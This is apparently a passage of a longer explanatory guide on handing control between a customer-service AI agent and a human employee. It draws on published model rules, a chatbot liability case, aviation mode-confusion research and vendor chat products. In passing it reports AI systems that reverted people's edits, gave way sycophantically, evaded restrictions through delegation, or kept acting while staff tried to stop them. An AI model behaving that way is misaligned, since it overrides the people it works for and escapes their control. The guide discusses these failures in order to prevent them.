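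An action can take effect after the person believes the agent has stopped. Suppose the agent requested a Friday slot from the carrier at 14:01, Dana joined at 14:02, and the carrier confirmed Friday at 14:04. Once Dana books Thursday, Maya has two deliveries. When the agent resumes, it should check the outcome of every action it had started before it repeats or cancels any of them. It may cancel the Friday slot, since it made that booking itself and Dana's promise has replaced it, but only after the carrier has confirmed Thursday. Otherwise Maya could end up with no delivery.

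An agent should take more care with other people's changes than with its own. The first design agent that Son and colleagues built sometimes reverted designers' edits, perhaps because it judged from the canvas whether it had completed its plan. Such an agent can mistake a designer's edit for a step that went wrong and revert it to repair the step.

Designers edited the canvas for different reasons, and each calls for a different response from the agent. Some completed a subtask that the agent had not reached yet, so the agent needed to remove it from its plan. Others copied half-finished work to develop it separately, and the agent could leave the copy alone. Others changed one element to show the agent what they wanted, so the agent needed to apply the change elsewhere too. Dana, like the first group, completed a step in the agent's plan by booking the Thursday slot, so the agent should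 not book a second one.

The safest general rule is that the agent may freely revise its own work but should leave a person's change in place unless someone with the authority to remove it asks the agent to. If the change blocks the task, the agent should stop and ask. If the agent can't tell from the log who made a change, it should assume that a person did. Leaving 30 euros off Maya's bill until Dana answers a question costs the shop very little, but adding the 30 euros back would break a promise.

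The rule doesn't require the agent to build on a change it believes is wrong. It can pause before the next step and raise the problem, which does far less damage than silently reversing the change if the agent is mistaken.

### Resuming Maya's conversation

The agent can apply all this in five steps. Dana has just left the chat, and Maya has asked, "So what happens now?"

1. Re-read everything since the agent's own last message, including the handback record. That last message refused the refund. Since then Dana has waived the fee as an exception, promised delivery on Thursday before noon and asked for no vouchers.
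2. Check the live records on which the next reply depends. The bill stands at 499 euros, so the waiver has gone through. The carrier has no slot for Maya yet. None of the agent's own actions is still running.
3. List what is settled, what is promised and what is open. Maya doesn't owe the fee, and the agent already has her order number. Dana has promised Thursday but still has to book it.
4. Drop or redo the steps that no longer fit. The explanation of the fee, the search for any free slot and the voucher all go, and the summary of the bill needs the new total.
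5. Continue from the point that matters most to the user. Maya asked what happens next, so the reply should start with the delivery.

The agent could then write:

> Dana is arranging your delivery for Thursday before noon. The carrier hasn't confirmed the slot yet, and I'll message you here when it does. The 30 euro delivery fee is off your bill, so your total is now 499 euros.

In this reply, the agent keeps the promise without presenting the slot as booked. It doesn't reopen the question of the fee or ask Maya for anything she has already given. The installation instructions can wait for the next message, when she knows the machine is coming.

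The second step matters most when the records don't match what Dana said. If the bill still showed 529 euros, Dana's decision to waive the fee would stand, but the fee would still need to be removed. The agent should then ask Dana to remove it, or remove it on her authority if the operator allows that. It could tell Maya, "Dana has waived the delivery fee. It's still on your bill, and I've asked her to take it off." If the agent skipped the lookup, it would tell Maya that the fee was gone, and she would then find it on her next statement.

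The agent has to repeat some of this before each later action, because Dana or a colleague may change something after the handback. Suppose that at 15:30 the carrier confirms delivery for Thursday, and at 15:40 Maya phones the shop and a colleague of Dana's moves it to Saturday. If the agent has prepared its confirmation but not yet sent it, that message is now out of date too. Checking the delivery record again before sending would stop the agent from telling Maya to wait at home on the wrong day.

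## When may the agent contradict the person who stepped in?

Suppose Dana promised Maya delivery on Thursday morning but hasn't booked a slot, and the agent checks the carrier's schedule after the handback and finds that Thursday is now full. Repeating the promise would mislead Maya, but telling her that no van is coming would contradict an employee who has more authority than the agent and may know another way to get the machine there.

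How much justification the agent needs depends on how it contradicts Dana. A private message takes her a few seconds to read and does little harm if the agent is wrong, so mild doubt is enough reason to send one. The agent needs better evidence before it tells Maya something different, because Maya then has to work out whom to believe. However strong its evidence, the agent would need authority to act against Dana's decision, such as by putting the fee back on the bill.

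### Five kinds of statement

| Kind | Example from Dana | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision within her authority | "I am waiving the delivery fee." | Carry it out, and raise any doubt with her privately |
| Promise about the future | "It will arrive on Thursday before noon." | Help to keep it, and warn Maya if it is at risk |
| Factual claim | "You can leave the transport bolts in for the first wash." | Check it, and correct it if a better source contradicts it |
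| Instruction to the agent | "Offer no vouchers." | Follow it, unless that would mean deceiving or harming Maya |
| Tone or opinion | "Honestly, I'd have bought the cheaper one." | Leave it alone, without having to agree |

A decision takes effect because Dana has the authority to make it. Once she waives the fee, Maya doesn't owe it, no lookup could prove otherwise, and the agent's earlier refusal is out of date. But Dana's authority doesn't determine whether her factual claims are true.

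A promise is both an obligation and a prediction. If Thursday is full, the prediction may fail, but the shop still owes Maya what Dana promised or some substitute for it. The agent can therefore tell her the delivery is in doubt without suggesting she has no claim to it.

A sentence can also contain both a factual claim and a decision. Suppose Dana writes, "The carrier lost your machine, so I'm waiving the fee," but the order log shows that the machine never left the shop's warehouse. The agent can correct the reason if it matters to Maya, but the waiver still stands.

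### The argument for deferring to Dana

The agent has four reasons to defer to Dana: she has authority that the agent lacks, she may know more, she answers to the shop for the result, and Maya has relied on her words. These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of statement than for others.

The strongest reason for the agent to leave Dana's decisions alone is that she has the authority to make them, but that authority has limits. If she may waive fees of up to 50 euros but takes 499 euros off the bill, the agent should ask her or her manager about it. It shouldn't restore the charge on its own, since someone may have approved the larger amount.

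Whether Dana knows more depends on the question. Suppose she and the agent disagree about something with a yes-or-no answer, so that exactly one of them is right. If the agent answers such questions correctly with probability *a* and Dana with probability *d*, and their errors are independent, the agent is right in this share of their disagreements:

*P* = *a*(1 − *d*) / (*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)).

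With invented figures for three questions, the results differ widely:

| Question | *a* | *d* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover this case? | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Is there a free slot, according to a reliable live schedule? | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Is there a free slot, if the depot also gives some out by phone? | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

An agent that is right about policy 80% of the time is right in only about one in six of its disagreements with Dana, so it should defer to her on policy even though it is usually correct. When they disagree about a live schedule, the agent is right far more often, unless Dana has access to slots that the schedule doesn't show. The agent can rarely rule that out, so it has good reason to ask her before saying Thursday is impossible.

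Dana's statement can also become wrong without any mistake on her part. There may have been a free slot when she wrote at 14:05 and none when the agent looked at 14:12. For anything that changes by the minute, the time of each observation matters more than who made it.

Dana's responsibility for the result is a reason to let her make the judgement calls, but it also means she needs to hear about problems. If, out of deference, the agent doesn't mention that the schedule is full, Dana will have to answer for a broken promise that she could still have corrected at 14:12.

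Maya's reliance on what Dana told her is a reason to honour the waiver, because she may have agreed to wait for the machine in return. If Dana told her something false, that reliance is also a reason to correct the error soon, before Maya acts on it.

In the case of the transport bolts, the agent shouldn't even wait for Dana. These bolts hold the drum still while the machine is being moved, and running the machine with them in can make it shake violently enough to damage itself. If the manual tells owners to remove them before the first wash, the agent should tell Maya immediately and inform Dana afterwards. If the agent is wrong, Maya has only removed some bolts early. It makes sense to correct first and ask later whenever delay could hurt the user and a mistaken correction would do her little harm.

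### Anthropic's rules on operators and users

Two AI companies have published detailed rules about whose instructions their models should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines a "principal" as someone whose instructions the company's model, Claude, should give weight to. The three kinds of principal are Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should treat an operator roughly like a trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions even if the operator gives no reason. It should treat a user like a trusted adult member of the public. Claude should normally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but users have some protections that operators can't remove.

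When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should usually follow the operator. Exceptions include instructions to actively harm users, withhold information in ways that damage their interests, or keep them from help they urgently need. Anthropic distinguishes between an operator limiting Claude's help and an operator using Claude against its users.

Dana's voucher note limits what the agent can do, so the agent should follow it. If Maya asks for a voucher, the agent should still tell her that it can't help with that, even if it can't explain why, so that she can ask elsewhere. But the agent should not follow an instruction to tell her that Thursday is confirmed when it isn't, because she might take a morning off work for nothing.

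These rules don't settle Dana's status. She speaks for the operator, but Claude should normally assume that the operator isn't taking part live. She writes in the chat as a user does, but she isn't the customer. Anthropic also describes participants who aren't principals, such as the other party in a conversation that Claude translates. A participant's status depends on their role in the conversation, and under the constitution Claude should use discernment when roles are unclear.

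How the shop labels Dana's words could therefore determine which of them the agent follows. Anthropic wants Claude to give only a user's level of trust to unverified text in a user's message that supposedly comes from the operator, though Claude can be less wary of requests for more caution. If Dana's words appeared under Maya's label with nothing to verify them, the agent would probably follow the restriction "offer no vouchers", since it could accept that request from anyone. It would probably ignore the concession "the fee is waived".

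### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI already wanted its models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer.

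OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, explains that when two instructions conflict, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of the higher-ranking one. Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. If Dana writes "keep her happy", that doesn't permit the agent to invent a delivery slot. Anthropic says more directly that, whatever the operator instructs, Claude should by default not mislead users in ways that could really harm them or that they would mind.

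In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec also warns against the opposite error, in which a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers. If Maya's agent predicts, for example, that Dana would withdraw her promise if she saw the full schedule, it should show her the schedule and let her decide.

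The user may also repeat an intervener's mistake to the agent. Maya might write, "Dana told me I can leave the bolts in, so which program should I run first?" An agent that just recommends a program has accepted the false claim without stating it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August change to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises like this one.

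The distinction between developers and users also doesn't settle which one Dana is, so the shop needs to decide in advance which employees speak with the developer's authority and on which subjects.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, which a model may not always show. The German news site KIberblick, in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), cites OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. A shop can't assume its agent will refuse to mislead Maya just because the published rules call for it.

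### Who answers for what the agent tells Maya?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns an airline whose chatbot and website gave different answers. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights, applied within days and was still asking for a partial refund in February 2023, when an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

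Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

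Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, or know which part was accurate. By the same reasoning, the shop couldn't expect Maya to work out whether Dana or the agent was right about Thursday. A correction fails if it leaves her with two conflicting messages from the same shop.

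The case also shows why corrections must come early. Moffatt phoned the airline on November 11, the day of the first booking, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 per flight. The tribunal found no evidence that the employee said whether passengers could apply after travelling. It accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have taken a last-minute flight at full price. A correct answer before the booking would probably have prevented the loss, but the admission in February came too late.

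The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Hedley (2024), in a post to a lawyers' mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The airline also failed to submit the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence.

### When does Dana's promise bind the shop?

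Moffatt received damages for careless misinformation, which is different from enforcing a promise. Whether an employee's promise binds her employer depends mainly on her authority. In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, an employee can generally bind her employer when she acts within the authority it has actually given her. She can also bind it through "apparent authority" if the employer has made her appear authorized and the customer reasonably believes she is. The appearance has to come from the employer, so an employee can't create it just by claiming to be in charge.

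The shop lets Dana answer complaints in its official chat, so she appears to have authority to settle ordinary ones. If an internal rule caps her waivers at 20 euros and Maya has no way of knowing that, the shop may still have to honour the 30 euro waiver. It would have a much better argument if Dana had given away a 499 euro washing machine, since a customer might be expected to doubt that she could. Besides authority, courts in these countries generally look for something given in exchange for the promise, or for reliance on it. Other legal systems have their own rules.

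The agent shouldn't decide any of this in a chat. If Dana seems to have exceeded her authority, the agent should pass the question to someone responsible rather than tell Maya that the promise is invalid. Telling her that would mean taking a legal position on the shop's behalf, possibly a wrong one.

### Thursday is full

At 14:12 the agent found that the carrier has no slot left on Thursday, and Maya is waiting for an answer to "So what happens now?" The agent could write only about her bill without saying anything false, but Maya would still believe that the machine is coming and might stay at home for it. Dana would also lose time she could have used to find another carrier.

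The agent could instead state what it found:

> There is no delivery on Thursday. The earliest available date is Saturday.

Maya has just heard the opposite from Dana, so she can't tell whether Dana misled her or the agent has made a mistake. The reply also withdraws the promise on the shop's behalf, although Dana might have kept it by paying for a courier. The agent knows only that the usual carrier is full.

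An open correction avoids both problems:

> Dana promised you delivery on Thursday before noon. I've just checked with the carrier, and it has no slots left that day, so I can't confirm the time. I've asked Dana to find another way to deliver on Thursday or to agree a new time with you. I suggest not planning around Thursday morning until you hear from us. You still won't be charged the 30 euro delivery fee.

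In this reply, the agent acknowledges the promise, so Maya doesn't have to prove Dana made it. It says "no slots left" to avoid blaming Dana, who may have seen a free one. It mentions the fee because a customer who learns that one promise is in trouble may worry about the other. It doesn't say when Dana will answer, since that would be a new promise about someone else's work.

The agent must send its request to Dana before it tells Maya that it has done so. The request should let her decide without reading the whole chat again:

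> You promised Maya delivery on Thursday before noon. At 14:12 the carrier had no slots left for Thursday. Its earliest slot is Saturday at 9:00. Can you arrange Thursday another way, or should I offer her Saturday?

If Dana usually answers within a minute or two, the agent can ask her first and tell Maya only that it is checking the delivery. That may spare Maya an unnecessary scare. If Dana replies, "Don't tell her yet, I'm calling the depot," the agent can wait a few minutes, as long as it doesn't confirm Thursday. But if Maya writes that she is about to ask her boss for the morning off, the agent should tell her that the time is uncertain, because further silence would harm her.

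If Dana has gone home, the request should go to a colleague. If nobody is available, the agent can mention that Saturday is free and let Maya choose between booking it and waiting for an employee. It shouldn't book Saturday without asking her, because that would replace Dana's promise with something Maya never accepted.

### When Dana has overruled the agent

Dana may also overrule the agent when the agent's evidence still supports its answer. Suppose the agent had told Maya that her order doesn't include installation, and Dana then wrote, "Installation is included." The order record doesn't list installation. Dana may have misread the order or be adding the service free of charge, or the record may be incomplete.

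The agent should ask Dana about the discrepancy privately: "I can't find installation on Maya's order. Are you adding it free of charge?" If Dana says yes, the disagreement is over, because she has made a decision. If she insists that installation always comes with this model, the agent should show her the page that suggests otherwise. If she still wants Maya to have it and has the authority to grant it, the agent should arrange it.

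This is close to what both companies ask of their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) gives the example that Claude may voice concerns about how a user wants a bug fixed but should still try to fix it that way. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec has a section on accepting correction, under which models should also flag disagreements with decisions. The agent should raise an objection once and return to it only if it has new evidence. Otherwise Dana has to keep defending the same decision, much as the Boeing pilots had to keep reversing the same trim movement.

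The agent also shouldn't look for a way around Dana. According to Mowshowitz, another addition to the Model Spec prohibits models from evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action. Under that rule, Maya's agent couldn't ask another program to issue the voucher Dana has forbidden. It would also be underhand to ask one of Dana's colleagues for a different ruling without mentioning hers. The agent may report a serious concern to Dana's manager if it includes her decision in the report.

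Deference doesn't require the agent to pretend that it agrees. Suppose Maya asks, "So you were wrong about the fee?" If the agent apologises for a mistake although the fee rule is real, it tells her something false to keep the conversation pleasant. Anthropic's standard of honesty excludes even white lies. The agent could write:

> The shop doesn't normally refund delivery fees. Dana can make exceptions, and she made one for you, so you don't owe the 30 euros.

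The reply is accurate about the rule and doesn't reopen Dana's decision.

When the person who stepped in is the user, the agent should defer more readily on matters that are hers to decide. For example, Maya may reject the agent's suggestion to have her old machine collected, even though collection is free. The agent can mention once that it's free, in case she missed that, but she doesn't have to explain her decision.

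### Testing whether the agent gives way too easily

An agent can also abandon a correct answer as soon as someone objects. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid it, and OpenAI tests its models for it. Wu and colleagues found the opposite fault, self-doubt, in reasoning models, which sometimes distrusted true corrections.

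An operator can test for both faults by taking old chats and inserting employees' corrections, some true and some false, while the agent has access to records that settle the question. The table compares three imaginary agents on 100 such chats:

| Agent | Accepts true corrections | Rejects false corrections | Correct if employees are right 80 times | Correct if employees are right 95 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
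| Always gives way | 100% | 0% | 80 | 95 |
| Checks the records | 90% | 70% | 86 | 89 |
| Clings to its answer | 60% | 90% | 66 | 61.5 |

If employees are nearly always right, an agent that always gives way has the best total, even though it never catches an error. The operator should therefore look at the two rates separately. The test should contain only factual claims, because the agent should give way on decisions within the employee's authority. It should also include some false claims that could hurt the user, such as the advice about the transport bolts. Accepting one of those may do more harm than asking Dana many unnecessary questions.

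## How do people lose track of who is in control?

The agent can defer to Dana or correct her only if it is clear which of them is answering Maya. Suppose Dana closes the chat window, believing that this brings the agent back, but the agent doesn't resume until she presses a button. Maya asks, "So what happens now?" and gets no reply. Dana thinks the agent is answering, and Maya thinks Dana is looking something up.

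Aviation researchers describe this problem in terms of modes, which are settings that determine how a machine responds, such as an autopilot's modes for climbing and landing. Mode confusion is when a person is wrong about which mode the machine is in. A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. An automation surprise occurs when the machine then does something its operator didn't expect.

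Pilots first reported mode errors on modern flight decks in the late 1980s, according to Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*. Her review lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes. A mental model is a person's simplified idea of how a machine works.

Sarter and her colleague David Woods argued that automation had changed the problem. An early word processor changed mode only when its user pressed something, but an autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft nears a set altitude. A pilot can therefore make a mistake by failing to act, as well as by taking the wrong action. Pilots need what Sarter and Woods call mode awareness, the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

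*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what will happen next. Dana could have any of these difficulties. She may not realise that the chat is still assigned to her. She may know this but not realise that the agent stays silent while it is. Or she may not foresee that a timer will bring the agent back in half an hour.

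### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training for such a cockpit. An instructor played the copilot and air traffic control. The researchers built in situations that had caused pilots trouble, according to their earlier surveys and training observations.

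Before takeoff, researchers asked each of 20 pilots how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

During the final approach, the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the descent, and the symbols for that signal disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a problem. A chat window that removes a small "AI active" label when the agent stops would have the same weakness.

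Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode to reach it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots. The researchers compared this to talking to a colleague, who would understand that they were meant to reach the new target. Dana could similarly write the agent a handback note but forget to return control of the conversation to it.

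Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks. The gaps in their knowledge mostly appeared in rare, urgent situations, so an operator can't conclude from thousands of ordinary chats that its staff understand the controls. The experiment didn't compare different cockpits, so it doesn't show how much a better display would have helped. The pilots also described the aborted takeoff instead of performing it. A chat has far fewer modes than a cockpit, but the people in it have far less training than pilots, or none in Maya's case.

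### China Airlines flight 140

China Airlines flight 140 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer was flying the Airbus A300 by hand when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing. Thrust increased and the aircraft stopped descending. The captain noticed and told him to switch the mode off, but the crew didn't succeed. One of them then engaged the autopilot, which began commanding a climb because go-around mode was still on.

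The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. But the autopilot was in go-around mode, so the push moved only the elevator, the smaller control surface at the tail. The autopilot stayed engaged and counteracted the push by moving the much larger stabilizer to its nose-up limit. When the autopilot later disengaged, the stabilizer stayed there. A system meant to prevent a stall then increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further, and the captain took over without knowing where the stabilizer was. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell.

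Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission (1996) concluded that the captain probably either didn't realise the autopilot was on or believed he could keep overriding it. His experience on the Boeing 747 may have given him that belief. The first officer couldn't change the mode but never told the captain, and the captain didn't check whether the first officer had changed it.

Airbus originally included a warning sound for stabilizer movement. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound whenever the autopilot was in command. The commission thought a continuous warning would have led the crew to notice the change or suspect a fault. A chat operator could make a similar mistake by turning off every notice about who is answering because some annoy the staff.

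The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* notes that in 1993 Airbus offered a software change that let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only recommended the change, and the airline put it off until the computers needed repair. After the crash, US investigators recommended that a set amount of force disconnect the autopilot in any mode and at any altitude.

At Nagoya, as on the 737 MAX, the automation worked against the pilots by moving the stabilizer, in this case because their intervention had given them control of only part of the aircraft. The crash shows why a person who intervenes should either get full control or learn immediately that she doesn't have it. Several other faults contributed, so the crash doesn't show how often partial takeovers end badly.

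### Taking over only part of the automation

Cars also allow partial control. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) notes that drivers can switch adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance on or off separately. In some cars, turning the wheel firmly switches off the lane keeping but leaves the cruise control on. A driver who swerves around a pothole could then think she has full control while the car still controls its speed. This confusion is plausible, but the design alone doesn't show how common it is.

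Dana's takeover is also partial if it stops the agent's chat messages but not the actions already under way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot sent out technicians by mistake and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. The software should at least show Dana what is still running.

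### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) showed how a program can find such problems before anyone uses the machine. Rushby described the machine as a set of states and the events that change them, and described a plausible mental model of the machine in the same way but with less detail. The program tries every possible sequence of events on both and reports any sequence after which the two do not match.

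His example came from a simulator study in which a captain told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which cancelled the stored altitude limit. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This ended the levelling mode, and with the limit already gone, the aircraft climbed to about 5,500 feet.

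A pilot could reasonably believe that the limit holds until the aircraft reaches it or she cancels it. Rushby's condition for agreement between this belief and the machine was

*expected* = (*armed* or *levelling*).

Here *expected* is true if the pilot thinks the aircraft will stop at the set altitude, *armed* is true if the autopilot has a limit stored, and *levelling* is true if it is in the levelling mode. The program found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

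| Event | *expected* | *armed* | *levelling* | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false | yes |
| Pilot sets the limit | true | true | false | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | true | false | true | yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | true | false | false | no |

Nothing looks wrong after the third event, because the aircraft is still going to level off. The pilot's next action was harmless a few seconds earlier, but now it removes the only thing that would have stopped the climb.

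Other researchers had proposed a repair for this fault. When Rushby added it to his description, the program found a new disagreement that the repair had caused. After further changes, the program checked all seven states the system could reach and found no disagreements.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any moment. A light showing whether the limit was armed prevented surprises from the pilot's own actions, as long as she looked at it before each one. The modelled pilot always looked, but some of the real pilots in the simulator missed a change on the display in front of them. The method also depends on choosing a realistic mental model, and it can't be used to predict how often people will make the error it finds.

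### Three states of a chat

The same comparison applies to Maya's chat. Suppose the shop's software has three states. In "AI active" the agent answers the next message, in "human active" an employee does, and in "waiting" nobody does until the state changes.

| Event | From AI active | From human active | From waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent escalates | Waiting | No change | No change |
| An employee takes over | Human active | No change | Human active |
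| The employee presses "hand back" | No change | AI active | AI active |
| The employee closes the window | No change | Waiting | No change |
| Staff write nothing for 30 minutes | No change | AI active | AI active |

Dana's mental model has only two states: she answers while her window is open, and the agent answers otherwise. Maya expects a reply from whoever wrote last. The agent has only the transcript, which in this example records that Dana joined but not that she left. If Dana closes the window without handing back, their expectations differ from the actual state:

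| Time | Event | Who will answer | Dana expects | Maya expects | Transcript suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Dana takes over and greets Maya | Dana | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| 14:07 | Dana closes the window | Nobody | Agent | Dana | Dana |
| 14:37 | The timer brings the agent back | Agent | Agent | Dana | Dana |

At 14:07 all three expectations are wrong. At 14:37 Dana's expectation becomes right by accident, so she has no reason to learn how the software works. If Maya now writes, the agent may tell her that Dana will reply shortly, and both would then wait for Dana, who isn't coming back.

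Rushby suggested extending his method to several people with different mental models, such as a pilot and an air traffic controller. This chat has three states, and each of the three parties can have one of three expectations, which gives 3 × 3³ = 81 combinations. A program can search these instantly and list the events that lead to a wrong expectation. An operator could do most of this on paper, before a customer runs into the problem.

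### How chat products pass control

Vendors' documentation describes several ways to bring the agent back, the simplest of which is a button. In Asyntai's *Human Takeover*, an employee clicks "Hand Back to AI", and the agent answers the visitor's next message. If she instead chooses "Keep Control & Leave", the agent stays silent until she hands the conversation back. The guide warns that visitors will get no responses if she doesn't return.

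ChatbotGen's *Replying as an agent* describes a "Return to AI" button and a "Close" button, which are easy to confuse. "Close" marks the conversation as resolved but doesn't bring the AI agent back. If the visitor writes again, the conversation stays closed until someone on the team reopens it. An employee who clicks "Close" expecting the AI agent to take over will leave that visitor without an answer.

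Zendesk, which sells customer service software, ties control to the status of a ticket, the record of a customer's request. The employee remains the first responder until the ticket changes from "solved" to "closed", by default four days later. If the customer comes back on the second day with a new problem, they are still in the old conversation, and the AI agent can't answer. Operators can shorten or remove this delay. Zendesk's "handback" ends the old conversation, so the agent returns only when the customer starts a new one.

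In Norbit's *Human Takeover*, the bot is off while the employee is online and turns back on when she goes offline. For ten days after the takeover, the bot doesn't send its standard fallback message in that conversation when it has no answer. This spares the customer a useless "I didn't understand", but the customer may get no reply at all. The software notifies staff about messages the bot leaves unanswered.

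Dana can therefore do the same thing in four products and get different results:

| Product | What brings the agent back | If Dana goes offline without pressing anything and Maya writes |
|---|---|---|
| Asyntai | Dana clicks "Hand Back to AI" | The agent stays silent |
| ChatbotGen | Dana clicks "Return to AI" | The agent stays silent |
| Zendesk | The ticket closes and Maya starts a new conversation | The agent stays silent |
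| Norbit | Dana goes offline | The agent answers if it can |

An employee who has worked with one product may bring the wrong expectation to the next, as the captain of flight 140 may have done after flying the 747. Rushby proposed checking the mental model people learn on one aircraft against the behaviour of another to find out what retraining should cover. A shop that changes its chat software could do the same for its staff.

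The products also differ in what happens when an employee replies without first taking over the conversation. In Norbit's software, the reply automatically starts a takeover. ChatbotGen blocks the reply and shows an error if the conversation isn't waiting for a person. Both approaches are safer than accepting the message while leaving the agent active, because the employee either has control or knows she doesn't.

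### Two replies, no reply or the wrong speaker

If control changes while the agent is writing, both the agent and an employee may answer. Teo describes this fault in *AI Agent*, a feature request to the messaging company respond.io. Employees had to pick their own name from a menu to take over, and the agent still replied to the last message it had received before the change. The company later added a button that stops the agent at once, and promised "no mixed replies".

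In Maya's case, the agent might start a reply at 14:02:00, Dana might take over at 14:02:03, and the agent's refusal to refund the fee might appear at 14:02:08. If Dana's greeting arrives between the takeover and the refusal, the refusal looks like part of her answer. When she waives the fee a minute later, she seems to contradict herself.

Silence is harder to notice because there is no message to complain about. Maya can't tell whether Dana is checking with the carrier or has gone home. The shop's statistics may not show the problem either, since a chat looks much the same whether the customer gave up or got what she needed. Counting chats that end with an unanswered customer message would find some of these cases, but it would also include many in which she only wrote "thanks".

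When the agent returns without Maya noticing, she thinks its answer came from Dana. She might write, "As we said, please leave it with the neighbour," about something she told Dana on the phone. Dana can also lose track if she comes back from lunch and continues the conversation without realising that the agent has carried it on in the meantime.

Among 695 publicly reported incidents, Wang and colleagues found 88 in which people didn't know they were dealing with an AI or what role it had, and 42 in which an attempt to stop the AI or hand over to a person failed to restore human control. Reporters and volunteers collected these incidents, so the counts don't show how common such failures are. The 42 cases also concern people trying to get control back from an AI, rather than an AI returning after a person has left.

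### Keeping control with one party

The software should record exactly one party as in control of each conversation, either the agent, a named employee or a named team. In the state table, nobody is in control during "waiting", which is why nobody notices Maya's message. If the chat belongs to the complaints team while it waits, that team can get an alert after two minutes and its manager can see that the chat is overdue. For every event, including closing a window, the software should define who is in control afterwards.

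Dana should be able to see who is in control beside the box where she types, in words such as "You are answering. The AI is off." Rushby's light helped because the simulated pilot read it before acting, and Dana is likely to read the status before she replies if it is next to that box. The agent needs the same status in its transcript. Maya also needs to know who is in control, but a notice to her has to do more than display the status.

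Both sides should confirm a handback. Pilots learn to confirm aloud who has the controls, so that neither assumes the other is flying. In a chat, Dana would press the button and the software would check that the agent is running and has received the handback record. If the check passes, the software would show her "The AI is now answering." If it fails, the chat would stay with her. If she tries to close the window while still in control, the software should ask whether to hand the chat to the agent, pass it to a colleague or keep it.

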